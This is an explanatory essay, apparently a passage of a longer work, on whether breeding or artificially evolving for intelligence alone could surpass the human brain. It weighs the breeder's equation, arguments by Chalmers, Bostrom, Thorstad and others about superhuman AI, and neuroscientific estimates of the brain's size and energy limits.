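# Whether selection for intelligence alone would surpass the human brain, and whether humans are near the peak of intelligence

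## What selecting for intelligence means, and four ways of being near a peak

Human intelligence is a product of natural selection, in which an inherited trait becomes more common because its bearers leave more surviving offspring. Intelligence spread among our ancestors where its benefits for survival and reproduction outweighed its drawbacks. Suppose instead that a breeder kept one population for a million years and let only the best problem-solvers have offspring, however much food they needed and however few young they bore. Whether that population would end up smarter than people are today is an open question.

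Some philosophers and AI researchers expect that selecting for intelligence alone would far surpass the human brain. Others reply that humans are already near the peak of intelligence, so even a million years of such breeding would gain little. The two sides often misunderstand each other because "near the peak" can mean at least four things, and a person can believe any one of them without believing the others. Understanding what the breeder is doing helps to distinguish them.

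### Variation, inheritance and selection

Selection changes a population only if its members differ from one another, the differences pass at least partly from parents to offspring, and they affect how many offspring each member leaves. A breeder who starts with identical clones has nothing to choose between. If people differ in reading ability only because of their schooling, breeding from the best readers will produce children who, with average schooling, read no better than the average of the previous generation.

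The fitness function is the rule that decides which variants get copied, and the kinds of selection differ mostly in this rule. In nature nobody chooses the rule, and fitness depends on the number of surviving descendants. All of an animal's traits affect that number at once, including its disease resistance, appetite, success in finding mates and intelligence. A mutation that made its carriers much better at solving problems but left them with a fifth fewer surviving children would normally die out.

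Breeders replace natural selection with their own rule. A dairy farmer ranks cows by milk yield and breeds from the highest-ranked. Natural selection does not disappear entirely, since a cow has to reach maturity and conceive before her yield matters, but the farmer can feed and treat animals that would not survive a winter outdoors.

The population can also be computer programs. A computer alters each program slightly at random, runs all the variants on a set of problems, copies those with the best scores, deletes the others and begins again. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) calls this artificial evolution and counts it among the possible routes to human-level AI. Engineers already use evolutionary searches for narrower purposes. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions faster methods of multiplying matrices (tables of numbers) and improved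 chip circuits among the results.

Selection for intelligence alone keeps variants only for their cognitive performance, regardless of their effects on energy use, growth or fertility. A computer search can come close to this because a program has no body to feed and needs only computing time to run. Breeding animals or people is a rougher approximation. Neither a programmer nor a breeder can observe intelligence directly, so both have to select on a proxy, such as a test score, and a population can get better at the test without getting much better at anything else.

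### How far one generation moves

Geneticists have a short formula for what one round of selection achieves, the breeder's equation:

R = h²S

Here S, the selection differential, is how far the average of the chosen parents exceeds the average of their whole generation. R, the response, is how far their children's average exceeds that same generation's average. The trait's heritability, h², is a number between 0 and 1, roughly the share of the differences between individuals in a population that goes with genetic differences. *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation* (Hill, 2010) defines it more exactly as V_A/V_P. V_P is the trait's total variance, a statistical measure of how widely individuals differ. V_A is the variance in breeding value, which is the expected performance of an individual's offspring.

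In a hypothetical population, test scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, and a breeder lets roughly the top 38 percent reproduce. These parents average about 115, so S is 15. If the heritability is 0.5, the equation gives R = 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, and the children average 107.5. The other 7.5 points are lost because they came from things the parents could not pass on, such as good teaching, luck on the day of the test, or a favourable combination of genes that sexual reproduction breaks up.

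Heritability describes a trait in one population at one time. *Genes, culture, and scientific racism* lists treating it as a property of the trait itself as a common error. If a government gave every child the same schooling, the differences in test scores due to schooling would vanish, and the heritability of the scores would rise although no gene had changed.

The h² in the equation also suits only populations that reproduce sexually. An offspring copied from a single parent receives all of that parent's genes, including any favorable combinations. *Spontaneous Emergence of Multicellular Heritability*, a study of how groups of cells come to inherit traits, therefore uses a broader measure, H², which counts all the genetic differences. An exact copy of a computer program inherits everything that made the original good, so it can lose only the part of a 15-point lead that came from luck on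 the test.

The breeder cannot expect the same 7.5-point gain every generation. At 25 years a generation, there are 40,000 generations in a million years, and that many equal gains would total 300,000 points, which means nothing on any test. Hill explains that the equation strictly predicts only the response to the first generation of selection. Selection makes some gene variants more common and others rarer, which changes the variance available to the next round. Once every member of the population carries the favoured variants, progress stops until mutation supplies new differences.

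Animal breeders get around the difficulty with the infinitesimal model, which assumes that infinitely many genes each have an infinitely small effect, so selection hardly changes the frequency of any of them. Hill grants that this is biologically unrealistic but defends it because it works. The genetic gains in the milk yield of American Holstein cows, measured from 1957, are consistent with it. But a few decades of dairy breeding are very short compared with a million years. The equation describes the early response to selection and has no term for a trait's upper limit.

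### Intelligence, and what it might be near to

As a working definition, intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many fields. Researchers dispute this definition, and some deny that the word names a single thing. Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*, prefer "the capacity to realize complex goals", whether narrow or broad. Genewein and colleagues are guided by a mathematical measure, the Legg-Hutter score, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight. A program that plays superb chess but can do nothing else would rate poorly on both the Legg-Hutter score and the working definition.

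Whether humans are "near" the peak also depends on the scale. Korteling and colleagues point out that people look highly intelligent beside other animals but may rank quite low on a scale that runs from zero to what is physically possible. The existence of a ceiling is much less controversial. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, models AI systems that design ever better successors, and thinks that something would probably halt even the most explosive growth, though this could happen many orders of magnitude above the starting point. The disagreement is about how far humans are below the ceiling, and which ceiling people have in mind.

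### Four claims under one phrase

Someone who holds that humans are near the peak may be making any of these claims:

- **Biological limit:** no brain built of neurons inside a living body could do much better than the human one.
- **Local peak:** no small inherited change would improve the human brain, although a very different design might be better.
- **Learning efficiency:** no learner could gain much more skill than people do from the same experience and the same built-in knowledge.
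- **Little room:** the problems themselves leave little to gain above the performance of human experts.

An example in which one claim holds and the other three fail shows that the claim does not depend on them. The examples below are partly imaginary and are not evidence about which claims are true of actual people.

Working memory can illustrate the biological limit. Psychologists have traditionally put the number of items a person can hold in mind at once at about seven. If eight were the most any living brain could manage, because of the space and energy neurons need, and everything else about thinking depended on this number, human brains would be close to their biological limit. A small inherited change from seven items to eight would still help. A machine could have a far larger working memory, and by relating hundreds of measurements at once it could learn things from them that no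 person would find. There would also still be problems for greater intelligence to solve. Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar* gives the example of protein folding. A protein's shape depends on thousands of interacting parts, and researchers struggled for decades to predict it before the AI system AlphaFold succeeded. In this hypothetical world, a search over computer programs would continue past the eight items at which animal breeding would stop.

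The vertebrate eye is a standard example of a local peak. Its nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave through a gap that causes a blind spot. An octopus has its fibres behind the cells and no blind spot. Turning a few cells round in a human eye would only make it worse, so the poorer layout has persisted. Chalmers distinguishes two similar possibilities for minds. Humans might be at a limit point, as intelligent as any system could be, or only at a local maximum, with no easy path from systems like them to more intelligent ones.

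In the Association for Psychological Science's *Why Aren't We Smarter Already?*, the psychologist Thomas Hills describes a trade-off, in which a gain in one trait requires a loss in another. Bigger brains could mean more deaths in childbirth, and the pelvis cannot widen much without changing how people stand and walk. If small mutations could improve the brain only by enlarging the newborn's head, and the added infant deaths always outweighed the benefit, humans would be at a local peak. But a mammal whose young did most of their growing in a pouch might have a brain three times the size of ours, learn more from the same lessons and solve problems that no human expert can, which would make the other three claims false.

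A design is at a peak if no small change would increase its fitness, so whether it is at a peak depends on the fitness function. A brain can be at a peak for leaving descendants but well below one for solving problems. For example, natural selection works against babies whose heads are too large for the birth canal, but a breeder with surgeons to deliver them could keep selecting for larger heads.

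The AI researcher François Chollet, whom Towell quotes and disagrees with, makes the learning-efficiency claim. Chollet regards intelligence as a "conversion ratio" with a best possible value. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, where there is little left to gain once the ball is already very round. A best possible value does exist in theory. Genewein and colleagues describe AIXI, an idealised agent with the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. The mathematics of AIXI sets an upper limit on the data efficiency of any intelligent system. No computer can run AIXI, but real systems can approach it from below.

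A doctor who has seen a hundred cases of a rare disease might have learned everything anyone could from them. The doctor's learning efficiency would then be at its maximum, but ten thousand cases would still teach far more. A living brain that stayed sharp for three centuries could see that many and would diagnose the disease far better than any doctor now alive, so the human brain is far from the biological limit. A small inherited change that let people sleep an hour less would also help a little, by giving them more time to gain experience. And as long as doctors miss cases that a more experienced colleague would catch, it is possible to diagnose the disease better than human experts do now.

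The little-room claim is about the problems, so it can be true whatever is true of brains. In noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe), an attentive adult never loses, and a mind a thousand times more capable could do no better than draw against that adult. The adult's brain still may not be near any limit. A better learner might master the game after watching three rounds where a person needs thirty, and a slightly altered human brain might need only twenty. Chess leaves more room for better play, and according to *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the best programs can now give top human players a handicap of about 2.4 pawns.

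Chance can prevent further improvement as completely as perfect play does. Irreducible error is the error that remains for any predictor, however intelligent, because the outcome is partly random or because nobody can measure its causes well enough. Professional sport has a lot of it because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams evenly matched. The essay contrasts this with an invented sport called "heightball", in which the tallest athlete wins, so anybody could forecast the result and nobody would watch. If most of the problems that matter to people resembled noughts and crosses, or a match between equal teams, the breeder's population could surpass humans in memory, speed and learning and still do little better on those problems.

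## The case that selection for intelligence alone would surpass the human brain

People who expect the breeder's population to end up smarter than us reason from four premises:

1. Natural selection favoured whatever left more surviving descendants, and favoured intelligence only where it helped with that.
2. Greater intelligence had costs that often outweighed its benefits, so our ancestors lost many inherited changes that would have made them smarter.
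3. A process that ignored those costs would keep such changes.
4. Enough of these changes exist, and a search can find enough of them, to carry a population well past the human brain.

Almost nobody disputes the first premise, and the third is close to a definition of selecting for intelligence alone. The second is a claim about the past that some biological evidence supports. Most of the disagreement is about the fourth, because a breeder who could ignore every drawback might still gain only a few points before the improvements ran out.

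### What intelligence cost our ancestors

Shulman and Bostrom's *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012) lists the drawbacks. The two philosophers were asking whether engineers could produce human-level AI by rerunning evolution on a computer, and which parts of evolution's work they could skip.

The most obvious disadvantage of a larger brain is that it uses more energy. Suppose a mutation enlarges its carriers' brains and makes them better at finding food. The better foraging alone would give them 2 percent more surviving children, but their brains burn so much of the food that they lose 3 percent. In the wild the mutation dies out, but if a breeder feeds the whole population, the 3 percent loss disappears.

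Slow maturation has a similar effect. An animal whose brain takes two more years to develop has its first young later, so predators or disease are more likely to kill it before it reproduces. Short lives also reduce the value of learning. If most members of a species die by the age of three, they gain almost nothing from a talent for learning whose benefits take five years to outweigh its drawbacks. Shulman and Bostrom add that when weak selection makes an improvement spread slowly, it also delays any later improvement that depends on it.

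Much of natural selection also acts on traits unrelated to intelligence. Parasites evolve ways around their hosts' immune defences and the hosts evolve new defences, in an endless contest that biologists call a Red Queen's race. In an epidemic, people who resist the disease survive whether or not they are intelligent. Mutations that have always killed their carriers also keep recurring. A programmer could record which changes had failed, stop trying them, and guess the effects of a new change from those of similar ones.

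Epidemics and repeated lethal mutations slow evolution but don't change which brain it eventually produces, so a population with no parasites might reach the same brain sooner. The need for food, slow growth and early death have a larger effect because they change which brain leaves the most descendants. Without these three limits, that may be a brain that was once too great a burden. The second premise therefore depends on these limits, while the other items on the list mostly affect how long the breeder would have to wait.

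Shulman and Bostrom also say that evolution can get stuck on local peaks, and they suggest two ways for people to avoid this. One is to change the balance between copying the best designs so far and trying out new ones, for example by keeping some low scorers for a few generations in case their descendants do better. The other is to supply a smooth series of increasingly hard tests. Simple programs asked to prove difficult theorems would all score zero, so selection couldn't favor any of them. If the tests start with sums, some programs can score higher than others and be selected.

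We can't easily judge from our own history how often such a search would still get stuck. Shulman and Bostrom point out that even if only one planet in 10^1000 ever produced human-level intelligence, everybody able to wonder about it would live on one of those planets. This bias is called an observation selection effect. Evolving human-level intelligence may have been easy, or our ancestors may have been extremely lucky. If they were lucky, their success gives us little reason to expect further gains to be easy.

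### What machines escape

Unlike programs, animals bred for intelligence would still think with neurons inside a skull. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that human abilities are nowhere near a hard limit, largely because the brain works under many constraints that a machine can avoid.

A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a computer chip can run at about two billion cycles a second, roughly ten million times as fast. Nerve signals travel at up to a few hundred metres a second, about a millionth of the speed of light in an optical link. The brain's hundred billion or so neurons run on about 20 watts and have to fit inside a head, while a supercomputer can fill a warehouse. Brains also tire after a few hours and deteriorate over decades.

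Because neurons are slow, the brain cannot rapidly carry out a computation that needs more than about a hundred steps in sequence, according to *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book about the intelligence explosion. At 200 firings a second, a hundred steps take half a second. The brain compensates by doing many things at once, but a large computer can do that too, and it can also run far longer chains of steps.

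Copying may matter as much as speed. AISafety.info, a website that introduces readers to the risks of AI, notes that the computing power needed to create one model is enough to run huge numbers of copies of it. Each copy starts with everything the original had learned, unlike a chess champion's child, who has to start with the rules. Copying would also help the search, because a programmer could measure a promising variant's ability more accurately by testing thousands of copies on different problems than by giving it a single test.

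However, more hardware does not automatically mean more intelligence. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, objects that a dog that thought faster would still be unlikely to play chess. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, replies that nobody has run the experiment, and that an old Intel 286 processor, too slow to recognise live speech, could do so if it ran faster. But a faster 286 could recognise speech only if somebody had given it a speech-recognition program, and the dispute is over whether a dog's brain contains anything comparable for chess. Chalmers is closer to Walsh and does not count an increase in speed alone as an increase in intelligence, though a small gain in intelligence together with a large gain in speed could have some of the same effects as a larger gain in intelligence.

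The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that large increases in hardware may bring only small gains in intelligence. The best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had risen in proportion, computers would have become about 33 million times as intelligent, which few people would accept. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. But a chess program that gains a fixed number of rating points with each doubling of its computing power will still pass the best human player if the doublings continue, and chess programs did so long ago. Carlsmith's figures for speed and size are best read as evidence that a machine has much greater resources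 than a brain, and Thorstad's as a warning that it may take large increases in those resources to make a machine slightly more intelligent.

### Chalmers's extendible methods

Chalmers reaches the fourth premise by a different route, from the way in which people would build AI. In Chalmers's terms, AI is a machine at least as intelligent as an average person, and AI+ is one more intelligent than the most intelligent person. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. The step from AI to AI+ depends on an extendible method, meaning a method that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems:

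- If there is AI, an extendible method will produce it.
- If an extendible method produces AI, people will soon be able to extend the method.
- Extending the method will yield AI+.
- Therefore, if there is AI, there will soon be AI+, unless something such as a disaster or a decision to stop prevents it.

Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but it is not obviously extendible to higher levels. Chalmers notes that better sex does not produce geniuses. Brain emulation has the same drawback, because beyond a certain point, copying a brain more accurately does not make the copy smarter. Programming, machine learning and artificial evolution look more promising. For example, someone who had evolved a human-level program could improve the evolutionary algorithm or run it for longer. By the same reasoning, selective breeding makes reproduction extendible for as long as the population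 keeps responding to selection.

The second and third steps follow from the definition of "extendible", so the argument depends on the first. Anyone who calls artificial evolution extendible at the human level has already assumed that more of it would produce something smarter than a person. Walsh makes this objection about machine learning, where algorithms often stop improving at a task and no amount of adjustment seems to help. The algorithm that reaches the human level may also be one that people can't soon improve.

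Chalmers finds little initial plausibility in three objections he anticipates: that humans are already at a limit point, that they are at a local maximum, and that more intelligent systems are possible but our ability to create intelligence stops exactly at our own level. Physics and the principles of computation may set a limit on intelligence, but it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to reach it.

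How surprising it would be for humans to be at the peak of intelligence depends on the kind of peak. If no system of any kind could be more intelligent than a person, then the best that natural selection could do with living cells, while also keeping the animal fed and fertile, would have to match the best that anyone could do with any material. It is hard to see why it would. A local peak, for brains like ours, would be much less surprising. Populations climb to local peaks and tend to stay there, so a species examined at an arbitrary moment has a fair chance of being on one. The vertebrate eye, for example, has kept its blind spot for hundreds of millions of years. Chalmers's reply is therefore strong against a universal limit but rather weak against a local peak.

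Chalmers also argues, about local peaks, that minds can differ in an enormous number of ways, which leaves many possible paths upward. He adds that designers can use "hill-leaping" to go straight to a better region they see some way off, without building the worse designs in between. This helps an engineer more than the breeder, who can only choose among the variants that turn up.

### Returns that diminish

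Even if there is no limit at the human level, each improvement might be smaller than the one before. Chalmers calls diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this sort. If one generation of machines gains 10 percent, the next 5 percent, and each later generation half as much as the one before, the total gain will never exceed about 21 percent. Walsh gives a similar example, in which a system improves itself forever but never exceeds twice its original intelligence.

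Yampolskiy answers that returns can diminish forever and still add up to any total. The standard example is the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, whose sum eventually passes any number, although very slowly.

Gains that shrink every generation may or may not have a limit to their total. Suppose the breeder's first generation gains 7.5 points and each later generation gains half as much as the one before it. The total will never pass 15 points. If the second generation instead gains a half of 7.5 points, the third a third of it, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total will be about 84 points after 40,000 generations and still rising. Yet after two generations both populations have gained 11.25 points, and after three they have gained 13.1 and 13.75. A breeder who saw the gains shrinking at that stage could not tell whether the total had a limit.

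### The first species to build a civilisation

If much greater intelligence is possible, one possible explanation for why humans don't have it is that evolution has not stopped. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization" (quoted on the website organism.earth). He says we filled that role because we got there first, whether or not we were well suited to it.

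Technically Exists' blog essay *How intelligent are we?* supports this with an argument about timescales. Evolution took about 50 million years to get from the brains of rat-like creatures to those of chimpanzees, and only about 5 million more to reach ours. Farming began roughly 12,000 years ago, and at a steady pace, 12,000 years would account for about one four-hundredth of the change from the chimpanzee brain to the human one. Cities, writing and intelligence tests therefore arrived before our brains had time to develop far beyond what a civilisation requires.

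The argument assumes a threshold of intelligence below which no civilisation can start. *Is “human-level intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, a question-and-answer page for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, places this threshold between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees use tools and communicate, but they do not write or produce even mediocre science.

Suppose brains improve in steps of 1 and civilisation becomes possible at 100. The first species to build a civilisation will be at about 100, because it reaches 100 before any higher level and then develops civilisation too quickly for its brains to improve another step. This is true whether the ceiling is at 1,000 or 101, so the species can't tell from its own level whether it is far from the ceiling or almost there.

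The observation fits a near ceiling and a distant one equally well, so it is not evidence for one over the other. It rules out only ceilings below 100. Technically Exists makes a stronger argument by adding that the least intelligence needed for civilisation is unlikely to be the most that physics allows. That may well be right, but it repeats Chalmers's argument from coincidence, and the order of events in prehistory adds no support. Bostrom's point does answer the common objection that our brains must be at a limit because they have stopped improving. Anyone who makes this objection first has to show that they have stopped, and 12,000 years is too short a time to tell.

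The late start of farming is only weak evidence that human intelligence had reached a peak. People with brains much like ours lived for well over a hundred thousand years without farming, and then several groups with no contact between them took it up within a few thousand years, around the end of the last ice age. A more stable climate explains this better than a sudden rise in intelligence in several places at once. Our ancestors may therefore have passed 100 long before civilisation began and then stayed near that level, as a population at a peak would. But a hundred thousand years is only 2 percent of the time since the chimpanzee level, so a population that was still climbing steadily would not have got much further in that time either.

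Other sources make a similar argument without numbers. AISafety.info calls humans the first generally intelligent system that worked, and sees no reason to expect the first to be close to the best. *The Problem*, a statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) that warns against building superintelligence, describes humans as a young species and says that evolution has only begun to explore the possible designs for generally intelligent minds. First attempts are often poor, as the earliest aeroplanes were. This comparison is more persuasive for abstract reasoning, which evolved recently, than for the neuron, which natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve. MIRI gives the example of mental arithmetic, at which people are very far from the best possible performance.

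### Where the ceiling is

Walsh does not estimate the upper limit of intelligence. Any thinking machine has to obey physical laws, such as the speed of light, although Walsh expects the limits on electronic machines to be well above those on brains. Complex systems may also have their own limits. Walsh's example is Dunbar's number, an estimate, based on the sizes of primate brains and primate groups, that people can maintain only 100 to 250 stable relationships. Intelligence might have a similar limit. Walsh sees no reason to suppose that we are close to such a limit or that it must be far above us.

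Yampolskiy replies that the limits may be too distant to matter in practice. That is only a possibility, but Walsh's position also establishes only a possibility. The two disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Walsh argued against runaway growth in machine intelligence, but he predicted in the same paper that superhuman AI would arrive within 30 or 40 years. He therefore can't think that humans are at the peak of intelligence, and his doubt is about how far intelligence can exceed ours.

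Variation among people does not settle whether better minds are possible, though Carlsmith takes it as one sign that they are. The best mathematicians show that an average brain is below the peak, but they might be at the peak themselves. *Plenty of Room Above Us* says the gap between Einstein and a village idiot is much smaller than the gap between the village idiot and a mouse. If that is right, humans occupy a narrow band of the scale, which could be at the top as easily as in the middle. Carlsmith's other examples, machines that beat people at calculation and games, are better evidence because these machines perform above the whole human range, though only on particular tasks.

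Thorstad mainly argues against a stronger claim than the breeder needs. The singularity hypothesis, as Thorstad states it, holds that AI systems will improve themselves and quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. Chalmers supports this with a proportionality thesis, which says that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers cites the computing pioneer Alan Turing, whose design abilities were greater than the average person's by a relatively small amount, but who produced a computer while the average person produced nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single case from the earliest days of computing, when there were still easy discoveries to make. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with design ability in this example, since some of Turing's contemporaries were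 probably more intelligent but could not have designed a computer.

In Bostrom's version, the rate at which intelligence grows equals the effort that goes into improving a system divided by its "recalcitrance", the effort each further unit of intelligence takes. Bostrom suggests several reasons why recalcitrance might stay low. For instance, engineers could simplify the first emulated brain so that it ran faster, or train a system on a far larger library. Thorstad accepts that improvements like these could come quickly but denies that they would continue for long. Good ideas usually become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, yielded more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it yielded less than one. A single bottleneck can also hold back a whole system. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work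 but not the other tenth, the algorithm will never run more than ten times as fast.

Selection avoids some of these objections. No animal in the breeder's population has to design its own successors, so the argument does not depend on the proportionality thesis. Selection also does not have to work quickly. But helpful mutations can become harder to find, just as drugs can, and one part of the brain that does not improve can hold back the others. Thorstad says that none of these obstacles makes an intelligence explosion physically impossible. They are reasons to doubt a fast and lasting rise, but much weaker reasons to doubt that a population could end up well above us after a very long time.

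If the four premises are true, some process of selection could produce minds well beyond ours. The premises don't establish when this could happen, and Shulman and Bostrom could not estimate to within twenty orders of magnitude how much computing a programmer would save by avoiding evolution's inefficiencies. The premises also don't establish that selection is the easiest method. Shulman and Bostrom quote the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compares evolved intelligence with flight: birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible before anybody built an aeroplane. The human brain likewise shows that human-level intelligence is possible. No animal has evolved intelligence above the human level, so the argument that higher intelligence is possible has to rely on the fourth premise.

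## The case that the human brain is near its biological limit

Selecting for intelligence alone can produce a better brain only if such a brain is biologically possible. Some neuroscientists doubt that a brain made of neurons could be much better than ours, because nearly every improvement to one part makes another part worse. If they are right, the fourth premise is false for living brains, and selection would soon stop producing gains, however well the animals were fed.

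### Why a better brain is hard to grow

Adding neurons to a brain is of little use unless they can communicate, which they do mainly through axons, thin fibres that carry electrical pulses from one cell to others. If each of U units in a network had its own line to every other unit, the network would need U(U − 1) lines, so ten units would need 90 and a hundred would need 9,900. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, uses this formula to explain why a large brain can't connect everything to everything. In the human cortex, the folded outer layer that does much of our thinking, each small module connects to only about a thousand others, though a signal can reach any other module in about two steps.

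Even so, wiring takes up a greater share of larger brains. Hofman compared monkeys, apes and humans and found that grey matter, which contains the local networks of neurons, increases almost in proportion to brain volume. White matter, which consists of long-range axons, increases as roughly the 1.24th power of brain volume, so doubling the brain multiplies the white matter by about 2.4. White matter makes up 9 percent of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35 percent of a human's, and it would make up about half of a 3,000 cm³ brain.

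Longer axons also delay signals. Thicker ones carry pulses faster, but the physicist Vijay Balasubramanian explains in Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius* that doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use and speeds up its pulses by only about 40 percent. If a brain becomes twice as wide, a pulse has to travel twice as fast to cross it in the same time, and on Balasubramanian's figures the axon has to be four times as thick. Because the axon is also twice as long, it uses eight times as much energy and fills 32 times as much space. Large brains limit these increases by wrapping more of their axons in myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up pulses and saves energy, but the insulated axons are bulky.

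Smaller neurons would sit closer together and need shorter wires. Primates already have this advantage over rodents. A rodent species with twice the brain mass of another has only about 60 percent more neurons, because its neurons are larger. A primate species with twice the brain mass of another has about twice as many neurons. A rodent with as many neurons as a person, 86 billion, would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms.

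Neurons can't keep shrinking, however. They produce their pulses with ion channels, protein valves that heat alone can open. A large neuron has so many channels that a few accidental openings don't matter, but in a very thin axon a single one can set off a pulse. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin and colleagues calculated that axons become too noisy to use at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The thinnest axons in the brain probably fire about six false pulses a second, and slightly thinner ones would fire more than a hundred. Stiffer channels would open by accident less often but take more energy to open.

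Laughlin concludes that axons in the cortex are close to the physical limit on their size. But he doubts that brain function as a whole has a hard limit, and expects diminishing returns instead. People's brains also seem to differ in useful ways. Scientific American describes studies in which people with more direct connections between brain areas had higher IQs or better working memories. One of the studies tested only 29 people, and none shows that the connections caused the difference. If they did, a breeder could start by selecting for more direct connections, without making brains larger.

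### Hofman's largest useful brain

Hofman used the growth of grey and white matter to estimate how large a primate brain could usefully become. The model extends both trends to brains larger than any primate has. It then subtracts the volume of the neocortex, which is nearly all of the cortex and its wiring, from the volume of the whole brain to find the space left for the cerebellum, the brain stem and other structures.

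This remainder grows at first, but white matter grows faster than the brain as a whole and eventually displaces it. The remainder reaches a maximum of 366 cm³ in a brain of 3,575 cm³, which is about 2.6 times the volume of a human brain (about 1,350 cm³). It falls to zero in a brain of about 8,750 cm³, about 6.5 times the human volume, which would consist entirely of neocortex.

Hofman takes 3,575 cm³ as the brain size at which processing power is greatest. A larger brain would have more neurons in its cortex but would be worse at integrating their activity. In his model, modern humans have about two thirds of the maximum processing power.

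That fraction compares volumes. The parts of a human brain outside the neocortex fill about 245 cm³, which is two thirds of 366 cm³. Nobody has shown that a primate's problem-solving ability rises and falls with this volume, so the model gives no reason to think that the cleverest possible primate would be exactly 50% cleverer than a person.

Two other calculations that Hofman reports give similar sizes. Prothero and Sundsten studied the openings through which axons pass between the folds of the cortex and the white matter beneath. The total area of these openings is largest in a brain of 2,800 cm³, because deeper folding in larger brains narrows them. Cochrane and colleagues modelled how much information a brain can process per second. They estimated that the best size is about twice ours and that human brains perform 20 to 30 percent below that optimum, which would leave room for a gain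 of 25 to 43 percent.

All three results assume that larger brains would keep the present design. Hofman states this assumption and allows that new structures or more specialised areas could evolve. Design can matter a great deal, since a ceiling calculated from how rodent brains scale would have been far too low for primates, whose neurons scale differently with brain size.

There are two reasons to expect the brain's present design to last. In Scientific American's *The Limits of Intelligence*, an earlier version of the same article, the neurobiologist Heinrich Reichert points out that evolution can't start from scratch, and compares it to building a battleship from modified aeroplane parts. The neurobiologist Gerhard Roth adds that bees, octopuses, crows and mammals have the same basic circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation, although their brains look very different. When separate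 lineages evolve the same solution, there may be little left to improve. But all these animals have brains made of neurons, so the resemblance is evidence only about the best way to arrange neurons, not about other materials.

Hofman concludes that we have nearly reached the limits of biological intelligence. This is surprising, because the human brain could grow to 2.6 times its current volume before it got worse. Our brains are about three times the size of a chimpanzee's, so that growth would be nearly as large a step proportionally, although each added cubic centimetre would probably bring less benefit.

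### Birth and the mother's energy

Giving birth to a larger-brained baby and getting enough food to sustain its brain would become difficult well before the brain could reach 3,575 cm³. The usual account of the difficulty with birth is the obstetrical dilemma, which *The Obstetrical Dilemma* (Nelson 2016) describes and disputes. According to this account, the trade-off between upright walking and a larger head led our ancestors to give birth while the baby's brain was still small and undeveloped, which would explain why human babies are so helpless.

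Steven Piantadosi and Celeste Kidd added a feedback loop to this account, in which helpless babies need intelligent parents, intelligent parents need larger brains, and larger brains require still earlier births. Nelson objects that their model also allows evolution towards small brains and long pregnancies, so it does not explain why our ancestors evolved large brains and early births instead.

The anthropologist Holly Dunsworth and colleagues have a different explanation, in which labour begins when the foetus needs more energy than its mother can supply. Several facts fit this better than the obstetrical dilemma:

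- Human pregnancy lasts about 38 weeks, against 32 to 34 in chimpanzees and 37 in gorillas. That is longer than usual for a primate of our body mass, so human babies are not born early.
- Researchers have not shown that wider hips would make walking inefficient.
- A baby's broad shoulders, as well as its head, make birth difficult.

However, babies' heads nearly fill the birth canal, and natural selection could have pushed the limits set by the pelvis and by the mother's energy supply to nearly the same point. Which limit comes first matters to the breeder because a caesarean can bypass a narrow pelvis but cannot increase the energy a mother can supply during pregnancy.

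*The significance of the subplate for evolution and developmental plasticity* (Judaš, Sedmak and Kostović, 2013) describes the evidence for a maternal energy limit in apes and humans as good. It cites an estimate that a newborn's brain uses 87 percent of the baby's resting energy, while Scientific American gives 65 percent. A billion neurons use about 6 kilocalories a day, whatever the size of the brain, so our 86 billion use about 516. Twice as many neurons would need another 516 kilocalories a day, roughly the energy in a large sandwich. A forager might starve in a bad season without that extra food, though a modern family would hardly notice having to provide it.

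Cooking may have raised this limit once. Luppi, Rosas and colleagues (2022) report in *Oxygen and the Spark of Human Brain Evolution* that the brain uses 20 to 25 percent of the body's energy in humans, 8 to 10 percent in other primates and 3 to 5 percent in most other mammals. Great apes already spend up to eight hours a day foraging. Cooked food gives more energy and takes less time to eat, and the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel thinks our ancestors couldn't have fed 86 billion neurons without cooking.

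Luppi and colleagues also argue that the expanding cortex outgrew its oxygen supply, so parts of it came to rely on breaking down sugar without oxygen, which yields far less energy. Hofman expects the blood supply to be easier to improve, and thinks the heart and blood vessels could evolve to serve a bigger brain. Calculations suggest that heat and energy alone would not stop the brain from growing to ten times its present size. Hofman also thinks birth sets no firm limit, because the brain can do more of its growing afterwards.

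### When brain size levelled off

Human brains roughly tripled in volume over the last 2.5 million years, but the growth seems to have levelled off. Some Homo sapiens already had brains within today's size range about 300,000 years ago, and anthropologists disagree about whether the average has shrunk since the last ice age. Neanderthals had larger brains than we do, averaging 1,435 cm³ compared with about 1,300 cm³ by Nelson's figures.

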